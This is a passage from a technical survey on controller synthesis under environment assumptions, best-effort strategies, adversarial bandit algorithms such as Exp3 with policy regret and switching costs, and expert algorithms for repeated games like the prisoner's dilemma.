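Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, instead define an assumption as a non-empty set $\Omega$ of environment strategies. An agent's strategy $\sigma$ achieves the goal $\gamma$ under the assumption if

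$$\text{for every } \nu\in\Omega,\quad \mathrm{play}(\sigma,\nu)\text{ satisfies }\gamma.$$

If the designer writes the assumption as a formula $\omega$, then $\Omega$ is the set of environment strategies that make $\omega$ true whatever the agent does. If no such strategy exists, $\omega$ does not count as an assumption. This rule allows "moving from room 1 leads to room 1 or room 4", which describes how the environment responds, but excludes "the agent will eventually press the button", because the environment cannot make the agent press it.

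The implication is more demanding because it also covers environments that satisfy $\omega$ against a particular agent but don't guarantee it against every agent. In an example by Aminof and colleagues, the environment first sets a variable $y$ and the agent then sets a variable $x$. The assumption is "if $y$, then $x$", and the goal is "if $y$, then not $x$". To guarantee the assumption, the environment must make $y$ false, since the agent could respond to $y$ with not $x$. Every agent then achieves the goal. But if the environment makes $y$ true, an agent that makes $x$ true violates the implication, because the assumption holds and the goal fails.

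Even so, some strategy achieves the goal under the assumption exactly when some strategy satisfies the implication. Any strategy that satisfies the implication also achieves the goal under the assumption, since every environment in $\Omega$ makes $\omega$ true. Conversely, suppose no strategy satisfies the implication. By determinacy, one environment then makes $\omega$ true and $\gamma$ false against every agent. This environment guarantees $\omega$, so it belongs to $\Omega$, and no agent can achieve the goal against it. Existing algorithms for the implication therefore also solve synthesis under assumptions, in the same doubly exponential time.

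### Winning by making the assumption false

The implication is true whenever its assumption is false, so a program may be able to satisfy it by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a program to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

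In their technical example, the assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the assumption holds, the program must answer every request in the next round. A program that never grants anything satisfies this implication, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one too early, and either choice breaks the assumption.

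This assumption fails the definition by Aminof and colleagues because the environment cannot guarantee it against a program that never gives grants. A designer can detect the problem by swapping the players' roles and checking whether the environment can enforce the assumption. But some reasonable assumptions also fail this test because the environment needs the program's cooperation to satisfy them.

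*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that satisfies its specification by blocking another robot in a maze of six cells. The specification requires the first robot to keep visiting two opposite corners, provided that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. Each has to pass through the middle, so either can block the other. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot drives to one of the other robot's corners and stays there forever. The first robot never completes its own task, but it satisfies the specification because the other robot can't complete its task either.

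To fix this, the paper requires that the environment can still fulfil its part after every finite history. If the other robot does so whenever it can, both robots complete their tasks. Whether the environment could still succeed depends on moves that may never happen, so no condition on individual plays can express this requirement. The algorithm has to enforce it directly, and in the worst case the computation it needs still grows with the square of the number of states.

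GR(1) tools often include a weaker remedy, which requires the program to obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. This prevents the trick in the request example, where the program breaks its rule before the environment breaks one. The trick still works if the program only has to answer each request eventually, because there is then no particular moment at which it breaks a rule.

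### Best-effort strategies

When no strategy guarantees the goal, a standard synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealizable and returns no program. But the actual environment may be less hostile than the worst one allowed. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin ask for a strategy that no other dominates. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment in $\Omega$ where the other does, and against at least one more.

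Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and the goal is for both to cooperate in infinitely many rounds. No strategy can guarantee this, because the opponent may always defect. But always cooperating dominates always defecting, which never achieves the goal.

A best-effort strategy always exists. To construct one, we call a history winning if the agent can still guarantee the goal from there, losing if the agent cannot achieve the goal from there against any environment in $\Omega$, and pending otherwise. At a winning history, the strategy follows a plan that guarantees the goal. At a pending history, it follows a plan that succeeds if the environment cooperates, and makes a new plan if the environment deviates. At a losing history, it may take any action.

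Suppose a rival strategy succeeds against some environment where this one fails. The first history at which the two act differently cannot be winning, because this strategy would then have succeeded, and it cannot be losing, because the rival succeeds, so it is pending. Some environment would therefore let this strategy succeed after its own action, and some environment would defeat the rival after the rival's action. Since the actions differ, a single environment can respond in both ways and still guarantee the assumption. This strategy succeeds against that environment and the rival fails, so the rival does not dominate it.

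The proof also shows why there can be many best-effort strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating is one, and defecting once and then always cooperating is another. The first achieves the goal against grim trigger but fails against the inverted version from Section 1, while the second does the reverse, so neither dominates the other without further assumptions about the opponent.

Finding a best-effort strategy for an LTL goal takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis does. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) emphasizes that if the environment cooperates enough during play for the agent to be able to guarantee the goal, a best-effort strategy will achieve it.

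For best-effort synthesis, the implication can no longer adequately replace a set of strategies. *Best-Effort Synthesis* illustrates this with a droid that loads boxes at a port, where the rules require any droid that stops while boxes are waiting to be dismantled. A best-effort strategy under this assumption keeps loading. But an environment could break the rule by sparing an idle droid, and dismantle a droid that starts loading, on grounds the rules allow. In that environment, idling satisfies the implication because the assumption is false, while loading violates the implication. An idle strategy can therefore be undominated for the implication, even though it always fails in a port that follows the rules.

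*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) introduces methods for handling several goals that are unrealizable together. The methods maximize the number of goals the agent achieves and can use the environment's observed behaviour to do so. A prototype scaled well, with little overhead.

### Two meanings of "realizable"

In learning, realizability means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, as defined in Section 1. In synthesis, it is a property of a specification, and an algorithm can check it without information about the actual environment. Neither property implies the other. The arbiter's specification is realizable even though the program has no hypotheses. An agent that knows it faces one of the two heaven-and-hell environments of Section 1 has the true environment among its hypotheses, but the goal of reaching heaven is unrealizable because no single first action succeeds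 in both.

The learning question arises again once the designer makes assumptions, because the guarantee covers the actual environment only if that environment belongs to $\Omega$. The designer needs to know less than an exact model would require, since a formula can leave most of the environment's behaviour unspecified. Section 8 extends the idea to sets of probabilistic environments.

If the assumption is false, the program may do anything. Bloem and colleagues (2014) give the example of a flight control system that has to handle at most 100 planes arriving at the same time. When plane 101 arrives, a program synthesized from the implication may stop serving any of them. One remedy they survey requires the program to keep its guarantees despite up to $k$ violations of the assumption, as long as they are followed by a period without violations that is long enough for the program to recover.

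## Adversarial bandits when losses depend on past actions

A synthesized program meets an absolute goal, but may do anything once the designer's assumptions fail. Online learning sets a relative goal instead. The agent only has to do nearly as well as the best of a few simple alternatives, whatever losses the environment assigns. The standard model is the adversarial bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

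### The Exp3 algorithm

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks one of $k$ actions, called arms, and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Under bandit feedback it observes only this loss, while under full information it also observes the loss it would have incurred from every other arm. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give the example of a sender who repeatedly chooses a route through a communication network, where the loss on each route follows no stable distribution.

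Suppose first that the environment is oblivious, so that it fixes a table of losses $\ell_t(i)$ before play begins. If $X_t$ is the arm the agent plays in round $t$, its regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(X_t)\Big]-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

The benchmark here is the best single arm, whereas Section 1 used the best policy of any kind. No agent could keep up with Section 1's stronger benchmark. In the guessing game, some policy has the environment's whole sequence built in and always guesses correctly, so oblivious environments are not a learnable class in the sense of Section 1. An agent can, however, keep up with the best constant guess.

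Even this requires randomness, as in the guessing game. Against a deterministic agent, the environment can assign loss 1 to the arm the agent will choose and loss 0 to the other. Over $T$ rounds, the agent's total loss is then $T$, while one of the two arms has a total loss of at most $T/2$. If the agent randomizes, the environment can use the agent's algorithm and the full history to set each round's losses, but it must fix them before the agent draws its arm, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) emphasizes.

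Auer and colleagues introduced Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) presents a simplified version with a single parameter $\eta>0$, the learning rate. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw an arm $X_t$ from the distribution $p_t$, which is uniform in the first round.
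2. Estimate the loss of every arm. The estimate $\hat\ell_t(i)$ is $\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)$ for the arm just played and 0 for all others.
3. Add the estimates to a running total $\hat L_t(i)$ for each arm.
4. Choose the next distribution so that $p_{t+1}(i)$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\hat L_t(i)}$.

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent does not play the arm. The estimate for arm $i$ equals $\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)$ with probability $p_t(i)$ and 0 otherwise, so on average it equals the true loss. For example, suppose there are two arms, $\eta=0.1$, and the agent first plays arm 1 and loses 0.8. The estimates are $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and the probability of arm 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.46.

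The regret bound follows from tracking the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta\hat L_t(i)}$. Since $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$ for $x\ge 0$ and no loss exceeds 1,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}\;\le\;1-\eta\,\ell_t(X_t)+\frac{\eta^2}{2\,p_t(X_t)}.$$

A large loss for the agent therefore shrinks the sum. But the sum can never be smaller than the weight of any single arm $j$, which is $e^{-\eta\hat L_T(j)}$ at the end. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and comparing the two bounds on $W_T$ gives a limit on how far the agent's loss can exceed the estimated loss of arm $j$. In expectation, the estimate becomes the true loss and $1/p_t(X_t)$ becomes $k$, so

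$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(X_t)\Big]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(j)\;\le\;\frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\frac{\eta kT}{2}.$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the agent is slow to abandon bad arms, while a high one makes the second term large because the agent overreacts to noisy estimates. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln k/(kT)}$ minimizes the bound and gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{2Tk\ln k}$. For two arms and a million rounds, this is about 1,665, or less than 0.002 per round. Auer and colleagues proved that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{kT}$ in some environment, so apart from constants, only the logarithmic factor could be removed. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed it in 2009 with a different algorithm.

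### An environment as a list of loss functions

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the environment also makes all its choices before the game, but the losses may depend on everything the agent has done. The environment chooses functions $f_1,f_2,\dots,f_T$, where $f_t$ maps the sequence of actions through round $t$ to a loss between 0 and 1. In round $t$ the agent suffers $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ and observes only this number. As in Section 1, fixing the functions in advance does not limit the environment, because they already contain a response to every possible history.

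The environment is oblivious if each $f_t$ depends only on its last argument, the current action. It has memory bound $m$ if each $f_t$ depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. A fee for changing arms and tit for tat both have a memory bound of 1, while grim trigger has no memory bound.

The derivation of Exp3's bound never used the assumption that the environment is oblivious. It needs only that the losses of a round are settled before the agent draws its arm. The bound therefore also holds against reactive environments, but what it limits is external regret:

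$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

In the second term, the competitor plays $y$ in round $t$, but the environment responds to the agent's actual past. For this to happen in every round, the agent would have to play $y$ throughout while the environment reacted as though the agent had played $X_1,X_2,\dots$. No agent could be in this situation, so Arora and colleagues question why anyone would compare an agent with this competitor.

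A painkiller with a rebound effect shows how misleading the comparison can be. Each day a patient either takes the drug or abstains. Abstaining adds 0.1 to that day's pain, and taking the drug adds 0.9 to the next day's. Taking the drug always lowers the current day's pain by 0.1, whatever the patient did the day before, so the external regret of any policy is 0.1 times the expected number of days without the drug. A patient who takes it every day has external regret 0 but suffers 0.9 a day after the first. A patient who never takes it suffers only 0.1 a day, yet has an external regret of $0.1T$ over $T$ days.

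An agent with low external regret must take the drug almost every day. Exp3's regret bound of 1,665 over a million days implies that it abstains on at most about 16,700 of them on average. Its expected loss is more than 786,000 higher than if it always abstained.

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its external regret either by reducing its own loss or by increasing the loss of the fixed arms it is compared with. Suppose that after a certain action, every arm has loss 1 in the next round. An algorithm that finds this action and repeats it forever has almost no external regret, even though its loss is 1 in nearly every round, because every fixed arm has the same loss in those rounds.

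### Policy regret and the unforgiving first round

Policy regret instead lets each competitor face the responses to its own actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

This is the regret of Section 1 with the benchmark restricted to constant actions. For an oblivious environment, it equals external regret. In the painkiller example, the policy regret is 0 for always abstaining and about $0.8T$ for daily use, which reverses the ranking. Neri Merhav and colleagues used this comparison in 2002 for agents with full information, but did not discuss what was wrong with the usual one.

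No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive environment. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take an arbitrary agent and an arm $y$ that it plays in the first round with probability $p>0$. The environment assigns no loss in round one. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the agent's first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does after round one.

The agent's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Playing any other arm in every round would have given a loss of 0, so the agent's policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$. The agent plays some arm with probability at least $1/k$ in the first round, so an environment chosen with knowledge of the agent's policy can make the policy regret at least $(T-1)/k$. With two arms and a million rounds, that is about half a million. The agent's external regret is 0, because in each round from the second on, all arms have the same loss.

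This environment is the trap from Section 1, where the agent cannot recover from one wrong first action. Full information would not help, because the agent has to choose its first action before it observes anything.

An environment can also defeat a specific algorithm without a trap in the first round. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs its own copy of Exp3 on the agent's history and sets each arm's loss to the probability that Exp3 will play it next. Whenever Exp3 raises an arm's probability, that arm's loss rises too. Exp3's distribution therefore converges to uniform, and with two arms it loses about one half per round. An agent that always plays arm 1 does much better, because the copy receives losses only for arm 1 and lowers that arm's probability, which is the agent's loss.

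### Playing each arm in batches

Policy regret becomes manageable when the environment's memory is bounded, because an agent that repeats an arm for more than $m$ rounds starts to observe the losses it would get from always playing that arm. The bound also ensures that the direct effect of any mistake ends after $m$ rounds, so it serves a similar purpose to Ryabko and Hutter's recoverability condition.

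Arora and colleagues use this to convert any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. They divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds. At the start of each batch, the original algorithm picks an arm, and the agent plays it for the whole batch. At the end, the algorithm receives the batch's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

Let $R(J)$ be the original algorithm's bound on external regret over $J$ rounds. It plays $J=\lfloor T/\tau\rfloor$ batches, and its external regret compares each batch with one in which the agent had played $y$ instead, after the same earlier batches. In the first $m$ rounds of such a batch, the losses may still depend on the arm from the previous batch. They can differ from the losses of constantly playing $y$ by at most 1 per round, or $m$ per batch. From round $m+1$ of the batch onwards, all the actions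 that matter are $y$, so the losses are exactly those of constant play. Converting averages back into sums multiplies $R(J)$ by $\tau$, and the fewer than $\tau$ rounds left over at the end cost at most $\tau$. If $\tau>m$, the policy regret is therefore at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use $R(J)=\sqrt{7Jk\ln k}$. The 7 comes from the original analysis by Auer and colleagues, who obtained a constant of 2.63, the square of which is just under 7. The first term is then $\sqrt{7Tk\tau\ln k}$, which grows with the batch length, while the second term shrinks. With $\tau=(7k\ln k)^{-1/3}T^{1/3}$ both are of order $T^{2/3}$, and the bound is

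$$(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. In general, an external regret of order $T^q$ becomes a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

For $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $k=2$ and $m=1$, the recommended batch length is about 47 rounds, and the bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. The following table shows how the total depends on the batch length.

| Batch length $\tau$ | Learning, $\tau R(T/\tau)$ | Memory, $Tm/\tau$ | Total, including the last $\tau$ |
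|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,851 | 100,000 | 109,861 |
| 47 | 21,356 | 21,277 | 42,680 |
| 74 | 26,797 | 13,514 | 40,385 |
| 500 | 69,656 | 2,000 | 72,156 |

The recommended batch length isn't quite the best, because its formula leaves out the memory length $m$ so that the agent doesn't need to know it. This matters more when $m$ is larger. For $m=10$, the recommended batches of 47 rounds give a bound of about 234,000, whereas an agent that knew $m$ could use batches of 345 rounds and lower the bound to about 87,000.

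In the painkiller example, a 47-day batch with the drug has an average loss of at least 0.88, and a batch without it has an average of at most 0.12. Exp3 now receives lower losses for abstaining, and its policy regret over a million days falls from more than 786,000 to at most 42,700. Arora and colleagues left open whether the original Exp3 might have low policy regret without batches, and this example shows that it does not. Since its external regret is low, it takes the drug almost every day, so its policy regret grows linearly even though the memory bound is 1.

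Low policy regret does not imply low loss when every constant action is bad. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. Alternating between two arms incurs no loss, while playing either arm constantly incurs a total loss of $T-1$. Exp3 with batches of 47 rounds repeats its previous action in at least 46 rounds of every batch, so it incurs a loss in about 98% of rounds, yet its policy regret is zero or negative. The comparison could also include policies that react to the last $m$ actions, but there are $k^m$ such sequences of actions, so the number of cases to learn about grows exponentially with $m$.

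### Why switching costs force a higher rate

Arora and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$. The answer came from one of the simplest reactive environments, an oblivious one with an added loss of 1 each time the agent changes arms.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) constructs losses for two arms that follow the same random walk, except that one arm is always better by $T^{-1/3}$. An agent that stays on one arm sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which arm is better. When it switches, the loss changes by the random step plus or minus the gap. The agent needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to detect the gap in this noise, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it switches far less often, it cannot identify the better arm and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which also adds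 up to about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds.

A random walk drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1, however, so this proof had to allow losses without a fixed limit. Independent noise would stay in range, but the agent could average it out on each arm in turn and find the better one with a single switch. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, found a process between these extremes. The shared part of the loss in round $t$ equals its value in an earlier round plus a fresh random step. The earlier round's number is $t$ with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Every value is a sum of at most $\log_2 T+1$ steps, which keeps the losses in range with high probability. Each switch also gives the agent at most $\log_2 T+1$ useful comparisons.

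With this process, Dekel and colleagues proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\frac{k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}$$

in some environment with switching costs. Since a switching cost is a special case of memory bound 1, $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for memory-bounded environments under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. The match concerns only the rate of growth. For two arms and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 6, compared with an upper bound of 42,700.

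The result also implies that a bandit algorithm with low regret must sometimes switch arms often. If its ordinary regret is of order $T^{\alpha}$, some loss sequence forces it to switch about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times. For Exp3, $\alpha$ is one half, so some loss sequence makes it switch on the order of $T$ times in $T$ rounds, again up to logarithmic factors.

With full information, the agent can compare arms without switching, and regret with switching costs stays at order $\sqrt T$. A more general environment with memory bound 1 can remove this advantage. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) constructs an environment in which the agent incurs the loss from each action one round late, plus a switching cost. Every loss it observes in round $t$, for whichever arm, then includes the delayed loss of the arm it played in round $t-1$.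 It never learns what the other arm's loss would have been in that round, so full information is no more useful to it than bandit feedback. The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret, up to logarithmic factors.

| Environment | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Any fixed memory bound $m\ge 1$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
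| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

For switching costs, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, closed the remaining logarithmic gap. The best possible regret is of order

$$\frac{k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/k)}$$

as long as this is less than $T$. Playing a single arm throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches between two arms at a random time within the batch and gives more weight to the losses close to the switch, where the shared part of the losses has had little time to change. It also makes occasional detours to a third choice of arm, more often after a high loss, which cancel an error that batching introduces.

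The improvement is of theoretical interest so far. With the constants in Gan's proof, the upper bound for two arms and a million rounds is about 702,000, much worse than the 42,700 for batched Exp3. Gan's bound becomes smaller only when $T$ has roughly 380 digits. The algorithm may do much better than its proven bound.

*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) determines what an agent must observe to keep the $\sqrt T$ rate despite switching costs. Every pair of arms must include one that, when played, reveals the losses of both. Three arms arranged in a circle, each revealing its own loss and that of the next, satisfy this condition even though no arm reveals all three losses. If one arm reveals all three losses but the other two reveal only their own, the condition fails for those two, and the rate is $T^{2/3}$. The proofs are available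 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Oblivious and reactive environments differ even for external regret when the competitors may change arms up to $S$ times. If the agent knows $S$, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(S+1)kT}$, up to logarithmic factors. In 2021 Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert proved that no algorithm can achieve this rate for all $S$ at once against reactive environments. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, gave an algorithm that achieves it for all $S$ against any oblivious environment.

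*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference between oblivious and reactive environments. One arm always has a loss of 1/2. The other usually has a loss of 1, but sometimes its loss drops to 0 for a while. The agent has to keep trying the second arm to notice these periods, and most attempts add an extra 1/2 to its loss. In an oblivious environment, an agent that discovers a zero-loss period can keep playing the second arm until the period ends, which makes up for the losses from searching. A reactive environment can end the period as soon as the agent discovers it, so the agent still takes those losses but gains almost nothing.

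As an alternative to the memory bound, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the total effect of past actions on the losses to stay within order $\sqrt T$. This rules out both the environment that punishes one first action forever and the painkiller, whose memory lasts only a day but whose rebound effects can add up to $0.9T$. When past actions have so little total effect on the losses, external and policy regret are nearly equal, so the condition mostly avoids the conflict between them rather than resolving it.

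*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) keeps the memory bound but applies it to policies. The opponent's behaviour in each episode is a fixed function of the agent's last $m$ policies, including the current one. If the agent repeats a policy for $m$ episodes, the opponent's response stops changing, much as in a memory-bounded bandit when the agent repeats an arm.

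These guarantees require a limit on how long, or how strongly, the environment reacts to past actions. The agent can run Batched Exp3 without knowing this limit, although the algorithm's bound is only useful if $m$ is small compared with $T^{1/3}$. None of the guarantees requires the agent to have the true environment among its hypotheses, since algorithms such as Exp3 use no hypotheses about the environment.

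## Repeated games against opponents that remember

Batched Exp3 finds the best single action to repeat, but in a repeated game the agent may do better with a strategy that reacts to its opponent. Expert algorithms choose which strategy to follow from a given set of strategies, called experts. Like a policy, an expert recommends an action for every history. Standard expert algorithms choose an expert again in every round and guarantee low external regret.

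### Why standard expert algorithms defect

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma of Section 1 against tit for tat, with two experts, always cooperate and always defect. In every round, defecting earns at least one point more than cooperating, whatever tit for tat plays, so an algorithm with low external regret must defect almost always. With payoffs rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, Exp3's regret bound over a million rounds is 1,665, so it cooperates in at most about 8,300 of them on average. It then earns less than 1.03 points per round, while always cooperating would have earned 3.

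The algorithm's own experience does not correct the mistake. When it cooperates once after defecting, it earns 0, and tit for tat cooperates only in the next round. By then the algorithm has usually gone back to defecting, so it earns 5 points and credits them to always defecting. Because it switches so often, it almost never observes what sustained cooperation earns.

### Following one expert for longer and longer

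The strategic experts algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo introduced in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, follows each chosen expert for a whole phase. Phase $i$ has three steps:

1. With probability $1/i$, pick an expert at random. Otherwise pick the expert with the highest average reward so far.
2. If this is the expert's $n$th phase, follow it for $n$ rounds.
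3. Update the expert's average reward over all the rounds in which the agent has followed it.

The algorithm scores each expert only by the rewards the agent received while following it, which reflect the opponent's reactions. It does not estimate what the other experts would have earned in the same rounds.

Against tit for tat, a cooperative phase of $n$ rounds that follows a defection earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round. A defecting phase that follows cooperation earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The table shows the average rewards if the agent alternates between the two experts, the least favourable case for cooperation.

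| Phase $n$ of each expert | Cooperating, this phase | Defecting, this phase | Cooperating, all phases so far | Defecting, all phases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 1.20 | 2.71 | 1.38 |

The running averages are equal after six phases each, and cooperation leads from the seventh. Short phases of fixed length could also work against tit for tat, since two rounds of cooperation average 1.5 points per round, compared with 1 for steady defection. But another opponent may take longer to respond. The agent does not know how long, so the phases grow and eventually outlast any fixed delay.

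One guarantee for this algorithm requires no assumptions about the opponent or the experts. With probability 1, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as its long-run average while following any one expert. If these averages do not converge, the guarantee applies to their lower limits. If one of the experts plays a maximin strategy, the agent therefore averages at least the maximin value in the long run.

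However, an expert might have earned far more if the agent had followed it from the start. Against grim trigger, the algorithm sooner or later tries defection, after which always cooperating earns zero points per round. The agent ends up defecting for one point per round, which satisfies the guarantee, even though it would be earning three if it had always cooperated.

### Flexible opponents

To compare the agent with what an expert could earn on its own, de Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is flexible. This means that each expert $e$ has a value $\mu_e$ and constants $c$ and $\tau>1/4$ such that, if the agent follows $e$ for $s$ rounds after any history $h_{s_0}$,

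$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=s_0+1}^{s_0+s}r_t-\mu_e\Big|\le\frac{c}{s^{\tau}}.$$

The expert's average reward thus converges to the same value, $\mu_e$, whatever happened before. Tit for tat is flexible with respect to both experts, because over $s$ rounds always cooperating averages within $3/s$ of 3 points and always defecting averages within $4/s$ of 1. Against a flexible opponent, the algorithm's long-run average is at least the highest $\mu_e$ with probability 1, so against tit for tat it earns 3 points per round in the long run.

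Some such assumption is unavoidable. In an example by de Farias and Megiddo, the agent repeatedly plays matching pennies, where it wins if the two players show different sides of their coins. The opponent has a secret sequence of $s$ moves. It plays at random for the first $s$ rounds, and then shows tails forever if the agent's moves matched the sequence. Otherwise it continues to play at random. An expert that happens to play the sequence can win every later round by showing heads. An agent that doesn't know the sequence has only one attempt, and for $s=20$ a random attempt succeeds about once in a million.

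Flexibility can fail even for simple pairs of strategies. If both the expert and the opponent play tit for tat, their later moves depend on the last moves before the phase. They cooperate forever after mutual cooperation, defect forever after mutual defection, and otherwise take turns defecting, so the agent's average payoff is 3, 1 or 2.5, respectively. De Farias and Megiddo show that flexibility holds for finite automata (strategies with finitely many internal states) if the joint process always settles into the same set of states.

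A sequel, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, also by de Farias and Megiddo, weakens the requirement. It defines an expert's value as the highest long-run average that the expert can guarantee after any possible history. Against an opponent playing tit for tat, an expert that also plays tit for tat has value 1. Against grim trigger, always cooperating has value 0 and always defecting has value 1. The algorithm's long-run average is at least the highest value of any expert, but that value is calculated as if the agent had already made every mistake it could have made.

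The sequel also shows that the original algorithm explores too rarely to learn quickly. According to the paper's bounds, the number of phases needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$ with exploration probability $1/i$, but only polynomially with probability $i^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Exploring at a constant rate helps the agent notice when the opponent changes its strategy, but causes a small permanent loss. If all phases have the same length $L$, the guarantee falls short of the best expert's value by up to $c/L^{\tau}$.

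### All computable strategies as experts

Poland and Hutter extended this approach from a finite set of experts to the infinite set of all computer programs. Their algorithm, Follow or Explore, gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. In step $t$, it explores with probability $t^{-1/4}$ by drawing an expert according to these weights. Otherwise it follows the expert with the best score. Lower estimated losses and a shorter program improve an expert's score, which also includes some random noise. The chosen expert controls the agent for $\lfloor t^{1/16} \rfloor$ rounds.

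A program joins the set of candidates only after a waiting time that depends on its length, so the algorithm always handles finitely many experts. If the designer also limits each program's running time, the whole algorithm is computable. Its regret relative to an expert with weight $w$ is at most of order

$$w^{-22}+\ln(1/w)\,T^{9/10}.$$

The average regret therefore goes to zero at a rate of $T^{-1/10}$, whereas de Farias and Megiddo's first paper gave no rate. Poland and Hutter can improve the rate to almost $T^{-1/3}$, but only by making the first term even larger.

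These bounds have little practical use, as Poland and Hutter acknowledge. Cutting the $T^{-1/10}$ term to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. Each phase lasts one round until step 65,536, and a 10-bit program becomes a candidate only at step $2^{160}$.

The bound also compares the agent with experts in the situations that the agent's play has produced. In the praying and cursing example of Section 1, the praying expert suffers in hell along with the agent, so the agent has low regret there. The comparison is more informative if a good expert can repair earlier damage. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Poland and Hutter state that their algorithm is asymptotically optimal in such an environment if some computable strategy can reach an optimal course of play within a fixed number of steps.

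In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), Poland and Hutter tested a faster-learning version with only 16 experts, one for each deterministic way of responding to the previous round. Over 20,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to cooperate with tit for tat and with stricter opponents that require two or three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian agent that planned eight rounds ahead learned much faster against tit for tat and the opponent that requires two cooperative moves, but it never learned to cooperate with the one that requires three. It would have had to sacrifice three rounds to discover the benefit, and with its limited planning it did not calculate that this was worthwhile.

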